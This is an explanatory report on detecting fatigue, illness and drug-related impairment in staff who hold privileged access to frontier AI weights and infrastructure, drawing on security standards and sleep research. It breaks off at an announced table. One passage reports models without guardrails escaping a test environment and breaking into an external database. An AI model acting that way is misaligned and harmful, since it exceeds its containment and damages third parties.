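# Monitoring Impairment in Staff with Privileged Access to Frontier AI Systems

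## What impairment means for staff who control frontier AI systems

Impairment is a temporary or lasting loss of the alertness, judgement or self-control that a task needs, whatever the cause. It can result from lack of sleep, a fever, a new prescription, alcohol or a bereavement. In most office jobs it leads to poor work, but the consequences can be more serious for a few people at the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable models of their time). Their permissions let them copy a model, alter it during training, or switch off the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Monitoring for impairment means noticing when such a person is currently unfit to use those permissions, asking only what the law allows, and narrowing their access without treating them as a suspect. Searches found no public document in which an AI developer describes such a programme, so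 most of the vocabulary comes from medicine, nuclear regulation and government security offices.

### Weights, infrastructure and privileged access

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them against huge datasets until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because they condense all the expensive data, computing and improvements in method that go into a model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, and RAND estimated the cost at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but might be able to infer it from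 the weights. The thief can then use the copy without restriction or monitoring.

The training infrastructure around the weights consists of the computers, code, data stores and credentials that staff use to train and test models. Privileged access is permission to do what ordinary staff cannot, such as copying weights or administering a training cluster.

RAND limited its study to the theft and copying of weights, though it acknowledged that a model's integrity and availability also matter. For impairment, integrity and availability are probably the more pressing concerns, because an exhausted engineer is more likely to accidentally ruin a training run than to commit espionage.

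### Illness, impairment and fitness for duty

Medicine distinguishes impairment from illness. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose definition appears in ASAM's *Physicians and Other Healthcare Professionals with Substance Use Disorder (SUD)* (2020), considers a physician impaired when illness or injury leaves them unable to provide care with reasonable skill and safety. It specifies that "Illness, per se, does not constitute impairment". The American Academy of Family Physicians makes the same distinction in *Impaired and Clinically Deficient Physicians* (2019), where illness is the presence of a disease, and impairment describes how someone functions, comes in degrees and changes over time. So an engineer with bipolar disorder who sleeps well, takes her medication and does good work is ill but not impaired. A colleague who has been awake for twenty-two hours may be unfit to touch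 a production system even if in perfect health.

The definitions differ on cases like the sleepless colleague. FSPHP's *Physician Illness, Disability and Impairment*, a position statement from the federation of state programmes that help unwell doctors, treats impairment as implying an illness, although it counts burnout among the possible causes. *Physician Impairment*, from the emergency physicians' group ACEP, is broader. It covers "personal health problems or other stressors" and adds that in most physicians impairment is self-limited and responds to help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the broadest wording. Its *§ 26.23 Performance objectives* requires fitness-for-duty programmes to give reasonable assurance that workers are not under the influence of any substance, legal or illegal, and are not "mentally or physically impaired from any cause" in a way that affects safe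 and competent work.

The NRC uses "fitness for duty" to mean being able to do a given job safely and reliably at a given time. The term covers fatigue as well as drugs. *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), requires a nuclear licensee to assess a worker for fatigue when someone observes reduced alertness that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. A colleague can notice this without knowing the worker's medical history. This is a functional standard, meaning that it concerns what a person can do at work rather than what diagnosis they have. The NRC treats health conditions similarly in *§ 60.162 Physical requirements*. Anyone selecting staff for work important to safety must consider conditions that might impair judgement or coordination, but such conditions "need not categorically disqualify a person".

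The NRC's "any cause" is the better starting point for AI staff because it includes a healthy engineer at the end of a double shift. The wording is easy to adopt, but it would not carry the same authority at an AI developer, because the NRC's rules bind nuclear licensees and the medical definitions serve boards that can suspend a doctor's licence. An AI engineer has no equivalent licence to lose. An AI developer would also have to write down what safe performance means for, say, a cluster administrator before judging anyone against the standard.

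### Malicious, careless and impaired insiders

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or not. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes a human insider more narrowly, as someone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. Read strictly, this excludes a loyal engineer who deletes the wrong directory at four in the morning, because she has betrayed nobody. But the paper also classifies known cases by intentionality, from deliberate to unwitting, so it seems to include people who cause harm without meaning to.

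US government definitions of insider threat include unwitting harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The National Insider Threat Task Force uses the same phrase in a definition quoted on CISA's archived page *Insider Threat Mitigation*. CISA divides unintentional threats into negligent and accidental ones. Negligent insiders generally know the policy but choose to ignore it, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Accidental insiders make a mistake, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address.

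Neither type quite describes an impaired person, and CISA has no separate category for one. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), an adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust also has no such category. He or she sorts incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, where "compromised" means that an attacker is using somebody's credentials. An impaired employee's mistake would presumably be recorded as an accident, with no indication that the employee would not have made it when rested.

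Impaired insiders are therefore worth treating as a separate category from malicious and careless ones. A malicious insider intends to cause harm. A careless insider could follow the rules but doesn't bother. *Unintentional Insider Threats* (Software Engineering Institute, 2014) gives the example of a guard who skips the badge check and lets in someone who sets fire to the building. An impaired insider wants to follow the rules, and at other times would, but currently cannot do so reliably.

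Martin and Mercer list four dimensions of trustworthiness: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Malicious insiders lack the first two, while impaired insiders typically keep both but lose some competence or consistency. A background check designed to find disloyalty therefore has little chance of identifying impaired staff. Deterrence is also the wrong tool, because fear of discovery doesn't improve a person's reaction time and may lead them to hide the problem.

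Some cases fall into more than one category. An engineer who drinks while on call is careless in choosing to drink and impaired when the alarm goes off.

### The roles concerned

Job titles vary between companies, so it is easier to go by what a person can do. Five roles stand out:

- Weight custodians control the storage that holds the weights, and decide who may read or copy them.
- Cluster administrators run the linked computers on which training happens, and can usually stop or reconfigure any job.
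- On-call engineers watch over training runs, answer alarms at any hour, and can restart a run or roll it back to an earlier state.
- Approvers of tests with safeguards off decide whether researchers may work with an unrestricted model, and under what isolation.
- Executives with override powers can grant exceptions to the controls that bind everybody else.

The fourth role has the clearest public evidence. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, evaluations often involve "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. The article also covers OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models without guardrails had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The incident shows how much can depend on someone's judgement that a test environment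 is sealed, though nothing in the article suggests that an employee was tired or ill. The other four roles are inferred from what it takes to run a large model, not from any published staff list.

A company's own list of such people may well be too short. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees gather access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs. An engineer who left the training team a year ago may still be able to stop a training run. Executives pose a different problem because the people best placed to notice something wrong usually report to them.

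### Four routes from impairment to harm

Researchers on accidental security failures have long counted the employee's condition among the causes. *Unintentional Insider Threat* lists inattention, stress, fatigue, illness and injury, and the side effects of drugs and hormones under "employee readiness", but does not measure how much each contributes. The Software Engineering Institute warned that its own "contributing factors" were only potential ones, because its research had generally not shown cause and effect. It also warned that most such incidents go unreported or lack the detail an analyst would need. The four routes below therefore rest on reasoning about the work, and nobody can yet say how often each one occurs.

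The most direct risk is a mistaken command. Administrative tools tend to execute commands as typed, immediately and at scale. For example, an engineer in the nineteenth hour of a shift might mean to clear old checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) from a test folder but enter the path of the live run instead, destroying three weeks of training.

A careless approval causes harm when someone else acts on it. It can also defeat two-person authorisation, which requires a second qualified person to consent to a sensitive action, because the second signature no longer adds any protection. In a hypothetical case, a manager taking strong painkillers after dental surgery approves a test of a model with its safeguards removed. The form lists an open internet connection on the test machines, which would normally have led him to send it back.

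Impaired staff can cause harm by failing to act on a warning. RAND pointed out that the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, but monitoring still depends on the person who reads the alert. For example, an on-call engineer with a high temperature might see an alert that an unfamiliar account is moving a large amount of data out of the weight store, mistake it for the nightly backup, silence it and go back to bed.

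Impairment can also leave a person more open to deception or pressure. Of the 110 unintentional cases that the Software Engineering Institute had collected by 2014, 44 involved phishing or other social engineering, in which an outsider tricks an employee into giving access. The tricks have since improved. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that it warns about outsiders who use deepfakes to deceive staff and privileged insiders who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the AI material as covering only manipulation and deception, which is the part relevant here. Suppose an executive who has slept badly for a week while a parent is in hospital takes a video call from someone with the face and voice of her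 head of security. The caller asks for an emergency exception to the rules on copying weights, and she grants it without ringing the head of security back to check.

Martin and Mercer mention that large debts make a person vulnerable to pressure, and a blackmailer could plausibly use a concealed drug dependence just as well. An employee who gives in to pressure knows what he is doing, so a case that began as impairment can end in deliberate betrayal.

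### Where monitoring fits in personnel security

Martin and Mercer sort the measures that protect an organisation from its own staff into three interlocking groups. Pre-trust measures, taken before someone gets access, are checks of identity, criminal records and work history, and sometimes a psychological assessment. In-trust measures apply once the person has access, and include continuous monitoring and aftercare. The third group, which they call foundations, includes governance and culture and supports the other two throughout.

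Monitoring for impairment is an in-trust measure. Alertness and judgement can change within a day, so vetting at the point of hiring cannot show what state a person will be in on a particular night two years later. Martin and Mercer make a similar point about malicious insiders, noting that most of the known ones became malicious only after they had joined.

Martin and Mercer's examples of in-trust measures still need some adapting. They mention confidential channels for raising concerns about a colleague's unusual behaviour, and software that flags odd activity on a network or tries to stop data leaving it. The reporting channel suits impairment well enough, provided that staff expect it to lead to help. The software is mainly meant to detect transgression, so it may miss an exhausted administrator who types a destructive command he is authorised to run. Martin and Mercer also concede that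 many personnel security practices rest on limited evidence, and that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of emerging insider risk.

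## What AI developers and security standards ask of staff today

Under public guidance on AI security, people who work near a frontier model may have to disclose their past, report foreign contacts, accept monitoring of their computers or live on site, depending on the level of protection. Nearly all of these measures are meant to stop spies and thieves, and they offer little help with impairment, such as a trusted administrator working after three hours of sleep. The guidance is about AI developers, so it does not have to be adapted from another industry. But it consists of benchmarks, drafts and recommendations, so it is poor evidence of what any company actually does.

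### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the security scale that later documents use. It grades a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. SL5 could plausibly stop the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. On staffing, RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and to run insider-threat programmes.

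A scale based on attackers does not naturally cover mistakes by well-meaning employees, such as accidentally wiping a training run. A developer could probably score high on it without asking whether its staff are fit to work on a given night.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale from model weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Personnel measures matter more for insights than for weights, which a developer can keep on a guarded server. Insights also exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The table lists the personnel measures in the benchmark for each level. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds to what RAND had already set out for weights.

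| Level | Personnel measures added |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Exit procedures for departing staff; security training; reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new hires; spot checks on compliance; software that looks for unusual behaviour by users and devices |
| 4 | Insider-risk surveillance; reporting of relationships; strict rules on foreign travel; review of publications and social media; remote work only from approved places; mandatory vacations and duty rotations; screening on leaving secure workspaces |
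| 5 | Government clearance, or an equivalent check, for certain insights; no remote work on insights; travel restrictions; onsite living quarters |

No entry concerns health, fatigue, medication or drugs. The mandatory vacations at level 4 come closest, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include them because irregularities may come to light while the usual operator is away, and so that nobody works unsupervised for too long. Vacations also let people rest, and a colleague who takes over the work might discover a run of careless errors as easily as a theft. A developer that wanted these benefits would have to plan for them, for instance by scheduling vacations after intense training runs rather than whenever the security team chose. Onsite living quarters could easily leave staff less rested, because someone who sleeps next to the cluster is the obvious person to wake when an alarm goes off.

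The RAND analysis treats human error as an opening for attackers. Experts rated several attack methods as feasible even for the weakest adversaries, including social engineering and the use of exposed credentials or misconfigured systems. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these methods succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. Some of those failures presumably involve tired or unwell people, though the ratings don't measure how many. At level 2, the main remedy for individual mistakes is training, which does little for someone who knows the rule but is too exhausted to apply it.

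The choice of experts may partly explain the gap. Twenty people took part in the workshop behind the report, half in person and half by worksheet, and the team also interviewed eight experts. The workshop participants' listed fields include security engineering, security leadership, hardware, supply chains, AI research and human intelligence (recruiting and manipulating people), but not medicine, psychology or occupational health. The absence of a fitness measure is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered one and rejected it.

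Cost is another possible reason, but not a very convincing one. The experts largely agreed about basic measures and argued about those that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. They disagreed more about whether the security justified the damage than about whether the damage would be serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation operates, and warn that secure buildings and vetting systems can take years to prepare. Keeping a spare engineer to take over sensitive tasks from an exhausted colleague would be expensive, but probably less expensive than a dormitory.

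### The SL5 Standard's staff sensitivity levels

The most detailed staff scheme for AI developers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit's project that is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something a company could build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists personnel security among the task force's working groups. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft dated March 2026. It aims to make developers able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements list contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but do not imply that these people endorse the whole draft.

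Under the draft, an employer assigns every position a sensitivity level, or SenL, according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The employer reviews these levels each year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. Obligations accumulate as access grows:

- SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access. Staff sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the employer monitors them, through periodic criminal-record checks and account audits.
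- SenL-2 carries the same basic agreement and the same kinds of monitoring.
- SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts, and restrictions on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds interviews with the employee and with referees. Staff must also give notice of travel and accept that certain actions need a second person's authorisation.
- SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. They face intensive monitoring of their dealings with the most closely guarded systems, special rules for custodians, and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

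Everyone from SenL-1 upwards also completes a "Private SF-86", as Thiergart and colleagues call it. The original SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire for security clearance applicants, and it includes questions about drug use, alcohol and mental health. The draft models the private version on this form but limits it to sources that a private employer can lawfully use. It leaves the detailed vetting rules to a separate framework document and does not specify which of the health questions would remain. The draft's own personnel sections contain no measures on health, fatigue, medication or drugs.

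After hiring, the employer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher level, up to every 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive role also triggers a new screening, as does a worrying event picked up by continuous monitoring. Even weight custodians go more than a year between scheduled checks. That may be often enough to find a new criminal conviction, but a month of severe insomnia or a course of sedating medication can begin and end between scheduled checks.

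Continuous monitoring is more promising in principle, because it runs between screenings. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce and build on security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST considers personnel records especially important to an insider-threat programme, because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. It also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns, and says lawyers should be involved. But people who are grieving, in pain or short of sleep also quarrel with their colleagues. A team that knows these signs only as warnings of crime could easily mistake an unwell employee for a hostile one.

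The draft makes that mistake more likely by sending every concern to its insider-threat programme, which brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. On a plain reading, a manager who sees an engineer nodding off at the console would report him to the same programme that handles suspected spies. The programme can suspend someone's access if risk indicators emerge. An impaired administrator may need such a suspension for a day or two, but the draft gives no doctor or occupational-health adviser a stated part in the decision, and it provides no separate route for a person who is merely unfit.

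### Why private vetting may not be enough

Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance, but doubt that it is strong enough. They have in mind a state operation comparable to 1,000 highly expert people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an operation could recruit an employee or get its own agent hired. A private employer can check criminal records and talk to referees, but it cannot search intelligence files or use the investigative powers of a state.

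Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. They leave open how to screen foreign nationals, and staff in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard. They also leave open whether the planned monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. California's laws are especially relevant because OpenAI and several of its competitors have their headquarters there. The paper's doubts about private vetting seem reasonable, but they rest on judgement about a very strong adversary, without figures on how often private vetting fails.

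Government help would be less useful for detecting impairment, which an employer is more likely to learn of from people who see the employee at work. The draft requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any two-person authorisation involving weights, and two authorised people to be present in the most secure rooms. Visitors without SenL-5 status, including SenL-4 staff, need a SenL-5 escort throughout. Thiergart and colleagues justify two-person authorisation as protection against a single compromised employee, which matters more when vetting is weak. The same arrangement would also let one custodian notice that the other is slurring his words, but she would need to have been told how to respond.

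### What developers have said in public

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is the closest thing the industry has to a joint statement. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It based the brief on material its member firms had published and on discussions with their security experts. The brief recommends that firms give staff only the access they need, keep records of permissions up to date, log what users do and look for anomalies. It also recommends that firms require two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks.

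The brief does not mention health, fatigue, medication or drugs, but it does note that insiders can cause harm unintentionally, which makes it more useful for addressing impairment than a scale that ranks attackers. The Frontier Model Forum presents limited access and joint approval as protection against both negligent and malicious behaviour. Both controls would also limit what an administrator with a fever could do alone, however the cause was classified.

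The word "negligent" is less helpful, because a firm that classes an exhausted engineer's error as negligence will probably respond with a reprimand or a training course and leave the on-call rota unchanged. The brief also recommends training staff about insider threats to improve "peer-to-peer accountability", but colleagues may hesitate to mention impairment if they have been taught to report only threats.

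The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations do not bind its member firms. The Forum offers them as a starting point and accepts that they may not suit every firm or situation. Individual companies' promises can also be narrower than the general guidance. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the security tier it applied to its more capable models in 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it was meant to stop. That exclusion comes from an older version of the company's policy and may no longer apply. It concerned deliberate theft, so even if it still applies, it does not show what Anthropic does about a well-meaning employee who is unfit to work.

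Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already use many of the measures at the two lowest levels. The Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practice falls short of SL5. Most of the stricter personnel rules described above are therefore better read as plans than as rules AI staff now work under.

### The 2026 espionage case

In 2026, attention shifted further towards spies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 includes a clause on vetting personnel, and in October the US government brought a criminal case against an OpenAI engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were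 encrypted. The engineer had joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorised to attend meetings in that room. In the same announcement, the FBI director called protecting technology like OpenAI's one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the charge is unproven, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) treats it as fact. The article reports that the 27 October indictment charges him with intercepting oral communications. It does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that in November prosecutors claimed to have found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings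 made at OpenAI. They also alleged that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer denies that he has any special or covert ties to its government. At an earlier hearing, the judge questioned whether he should stay in custody unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

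If the allegations are true, the case supports RAND's decision to treat insights separately from weights, because a recorder in a meeting room can capture plans and research results without access to the servers that store the weights. OpenAI told reporters that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

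The case gives less reason for confidence in the new standards' disclosure rules. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports prosecutors' claims that the engineer exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. The SL5 draft would require SenL-3 staff to report foreign contacts and SenL-4 staff to give notice of travel. But such rules depend on honest answers, which a spy has good reason not to give. They also flag many innocent people, since engineers with family abroad regularly have foreign contacts.

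The alleged plot came to light mostly through physical evidence and company records. ABC News describes camera footage of the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, and repeated queries in a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The company also used its own AI models to identify the device and where it came from.

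An investigator can look for a plot like this because it takes preparation. Prosecutors describe evidence spread over weeks, including a hidden object and a person in places where he had no legitimate reason to be. An authorised administrator's mistake leaves no such trail beforehand, so more cameras and stricter vetting would be unlikely to prevent it, even if they are justified after October 2026.

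### Reported hours and stress

The standards focus on spies, but press reports suggest that exhaustion is common enough to deserve attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that some people at AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. In August 2026 the BBC reported on work sprints of more than 90 hours. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken stress leave.

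These are staff accounts rather than measurements, and people may overestimate their own hours. Journalists also seek out striking cases, and those who agree to talk are not a random sample. The reports don't establish that these people held privileged access, and a researcher who works 95 hours on a paper poses a different risk from a cluster administrator who works the same hours. The accounts make it plausible that some people with dangerous permissions are badly short of sleep, but they cannot show how many.

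A 100-hour work week leaves 68 hours for everything else. Sleeping eight hours a night would take 56 of those, leaving 12 hours a week for meals, travel, washing, family and anything else. Most people working those hours will presumably cut their sleep. An 80-hour week would leave 32 hours after the same amount of sleep, which is tight but makes a full night's sleep possible.

A developer can measure working hours more easily than loyalty. Rotas, alarm records and system logs already show roughly when an on-call engineer was working, and a company could publish totals without naming anyone. But none of the personnel measures described above sets maximum hours or requires an employer to count them.

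Stricter security could even lengthen the working hours of the staff it covers. Suppose a company keeps two SenL-5 custodians in a secure room at all times. That takes 336 hours of work a week, so the company needs nine custodians at 40 hours each or five at 80, before allowing for illness and holidays. Vetting for SenL-5 is slow and few candidates will pass, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to hire only five.

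## How fatigue, illness, medication and drugs affect judgement

Fatigue has the clearest experimental results of any cause of impairment, and some are precise enough to compare the effect of a late night with that of a given number of drinks. The participants were mostly drivers, soldiers and students, so the results apply to AI developers only as far as their work requires the same abilities, such as watching a quiet screen, reacting to an alarm or noticing one's own mistake.

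### A single long day

Williamson and Feyer (2000), in *Moderate sleep deprivation produces impairments in cognitive and motor performance*, tested 30 transport workers and nine people from the army, once while they stayed awake for 28 hours and once while they drank measured doses of alcohol until their blood alcohol concentration reached about 0.1%. Because the same people took the same tests both times, the researchers could match hours awake to a blood alcohol level.

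Williamson and Feyer found that after 17 to 19 hours awake, participants did at least as badly on some tests as they had with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in Australia and much of Europe. Their responses on some tests were up to 50% slower than at that level. After longer without sleep, they did as badly as they had on the largest dose of alcohol in the study. Someone who gets up at 6 a.m. has been awake for 17 hours by 11 p.m., which is an ordinary time to be on call.

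The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Development of measures of fatigue* (2000) gives more detail on the eight tests. Sleep loss impaired performance most when people had to make a difficult discrimination or watch passively for rare events. In the Mackworth clock test, for example, a participant watches a pointer step round a dial and reports when it occasionally skips a step. Sleep loss had no effect on visual search or logical reasoning, whereas alcohol made people markedly less accurate at both. The popular claim that a tired person performs as badly as a drunk one is therefore true only of some abilities.

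The comparison also depends on time of day. *Is 17 Hours Awake Really Like Being Legally Drunk?* (2026), a review by Soon, a company that sells scheduling software, notes that the design did not separate hours awake from time of day. Participants reached 17 to 19 hours awake between about 10.30 pm and 1 am, when the body clock is already slowing people down. An engineer who answers an alarm at midnight faces both effects, so the distinction hardly matters for her. It would matter for a night worker who got up at 4 pm and reaches 17 hours at 9 am. The alcohol session ran from 8 am to noon, and alcohol would probably have impaired participants more late in the evening.

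Driving studies also show that sleep loss can impair people at least as much as alcohol. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* used a simulator and found that sleep loss slowed people's combined braking and lane-changing reactions by 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.12 seconds for alcohol. The participants felt equally impaired in both conditions. *Effects of stimulant drugs on actual and simulated driving* included tests on real roads, and many of these tests ended early because the driver was too tired to continue. After a sleepless night, drivers weaved more within their lane, by 4.2 centimetres on average on the usual measure, which is roughly the effect of a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08%.

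Software work has had less attention, but there is one experiment on it. In *Need for Sleep* (2018), 23 novice programmers went without sleep for a night before a coding exercise. Their code was about half as functionally correct as that of students who had slept normally. The students joined a group according to whether they could spare the night, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They were also beginners, and experienced engineers may have habits that protect them, so the result is a warning about tired programmers in general rather than an estimate for senior staff.

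### Two weeks of short nights

Long hours at an AI developer more often mean weeks of short nights than a single night without sleep. Van Dongen and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this kind of sleep loss in 2003. Forty-eight healthy adults aged 21 to 38 stayed in a laboratory and took repeated tests of alertness and thinking. Some were randomly assigned to spend four, six or eight hours a night in bed for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep.

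Performance in the four-hour and six-hour groups got worse day after day. By the end of the two weeks, the six-hour group was doing about as badly as people who had missed one whole night, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two. (Summaries of the experiment sometimes credit the six-hour group with two lost nights, which overstates the result.)

Van Dongen's team fitted a simple model to the lapses, the moments when a participant failed to respond in time. It treats about 15.84 hours as the longest that a person can stay awake each day without building up a deficit, and adds up everything beyond that. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, if one pretends that people sleep for all of their time in bed:

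- Eight hours in bed leaves 16 hours awake. The excess is 0.16 hours a day, or about 2 hours after two weeks.
- Six hours in bed leaves 18 hours awake. The excess is 2.16 hours a day, or about 30 hours after two weeks.
- Four hours in bed leaves 20 hours awake. The excess is 4.16 hours a day, or about 58 hours after two weeks.

A person who stays up all night and through the following day has been awake for about 40 hours, an excess of about 24 hours. This is close to the six-hour group's total, which explains how a schedule that many professionals would call normal can have a similar effect to an all-nighter.

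The participants noticed that they were sleepier but mostly did not notice that their performance was getting worse. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, their ratings rose by about one point on a standard sleepiness scale over the 14 nights, compared with more than two points after three days without sleep. The ratings of the four-hour and six-hour groups rose at indistinguishable rates, although the four-hour group was performing much worse. So an engineer in the second week of a sprint may honestly say that she feels no worse than she did last Thursday, even if her performance has declined.

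People also differ in how much sleep loss affects them. *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that these differences behave like a trait, with some people consistently more vulnerable than others. A few staff may well be right that they cope on six hours of sleep, but feeling all right is poor evidence of it. A manager who is resistant to sleep loss will tend to underestimate how much the same rota impairs other staff.

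One long night of sleep does not reliably reverse the effects of several short ones. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent five nights with four hours in bed, followed by one recovery night of zero to ten hours. The more they slept, the better they could stay awake and the faster they worked through mental tasks, but their sustained attention, mood and sense of sleepiness did not follow the same pattern. An administrator who returns after one long night may therefore work quickly again but still miss things.

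### What sleep loss damages and what it spares

Sleep loss seems to weaken the brain's reaction to mistakes. When people press the wrong button in a laboratory task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief signal almost immediately. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a systematic review, reports that this signal was often smaller in sleep-deprived people across several kinds of task. Results were more mixed for a later signal, which researchers connect with awareness of the error.

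*Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which participants who had gone a night without sleep made more errors when the task pulled them towards the wrong response, but no more than usual when the correct response was obvious. The brain's error signal shrank in both cases. Impairment can therefore be hard to see from outside, because people performed normally on the easy trials even though the system that should catch their mistakes was working less well. Pressing a button in a laboratory is very different from typing a command on a cluster, and a smaller brain signal does not prove that an accident will follow. But the finding fits a kind of mistake that worries system administrators, where a practised person does something routine in the wrong place and carries on.

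Evidence on decision-making is broader but less consistent. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a scoping review, found worse decision-making after sleep loss in 16 of 25 articles. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review, in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to risky decisions. These counts show the direction of the evidence but not the size of the effect, and they give small and large studies equal weight. Some studies in the scoping review found that several nights of short sleep impaired decision-making more than one night without sleep. In one of them, people took more risks after the short nights but not after the sleepless night.

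Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a dice game. The students shifted towards riskier bets. They could still use good results to guide their next choice, but they became worse at using bad ones. The effects of sleep loss often appeared after 15 or 20 hours. If the findings hold outside a dice game, a tired engineer whose first attempt at a repair fails may be too ready to try something similar again. The sample was small, young and entirely male, so it is far from certain that the findings apply more widely.

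Several abilities hold up fairly well after sleep loss, as logical reasoning did in the Australian experiment. *Sleep Duration and Executive Function in Adults* reports that sleep loss affects creative thinking more than thinking that follows rules, and that tired people fall back on habit. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average reaction time on a test of alertness rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after sleep loss, while accuracy on several other tests barely changed. Participants became faster at some of those other tests, perhaps because they had already practised them.

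This suggests that an exhausted administrator could follow a written procedure, hold a sensible conversation and solve a logic puzzle. She would be less reliable at watching an uneventful dashboard for three hours, or at realising that the procedure doesn't cover tonight's fault. A manager who phones to ask whether she is all right would therefore learn little from a lucid answer.

### Limits on working hours

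An employer can track its engineers' working hours, though it cannot see their error signals. US nuclear regulations limit the hours of reactor operators, maintenance staff and guards, among others. Under section 26.205, reproduced in eCFR's *Work hours*, the company running a plant must keep each of these workers to 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. Workers must also have a break of at least ten hours between shifts (eight in some shift changes) and one of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Breaks within a shift count as work unless the worker has a reasonable chance to sleep.

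A 90-hour week exceeds the weekly limit by 18 hours, and it may also break the other limits, depending on how the engineer schedules it. The table compares two schedules, both with the same starting time every working day.

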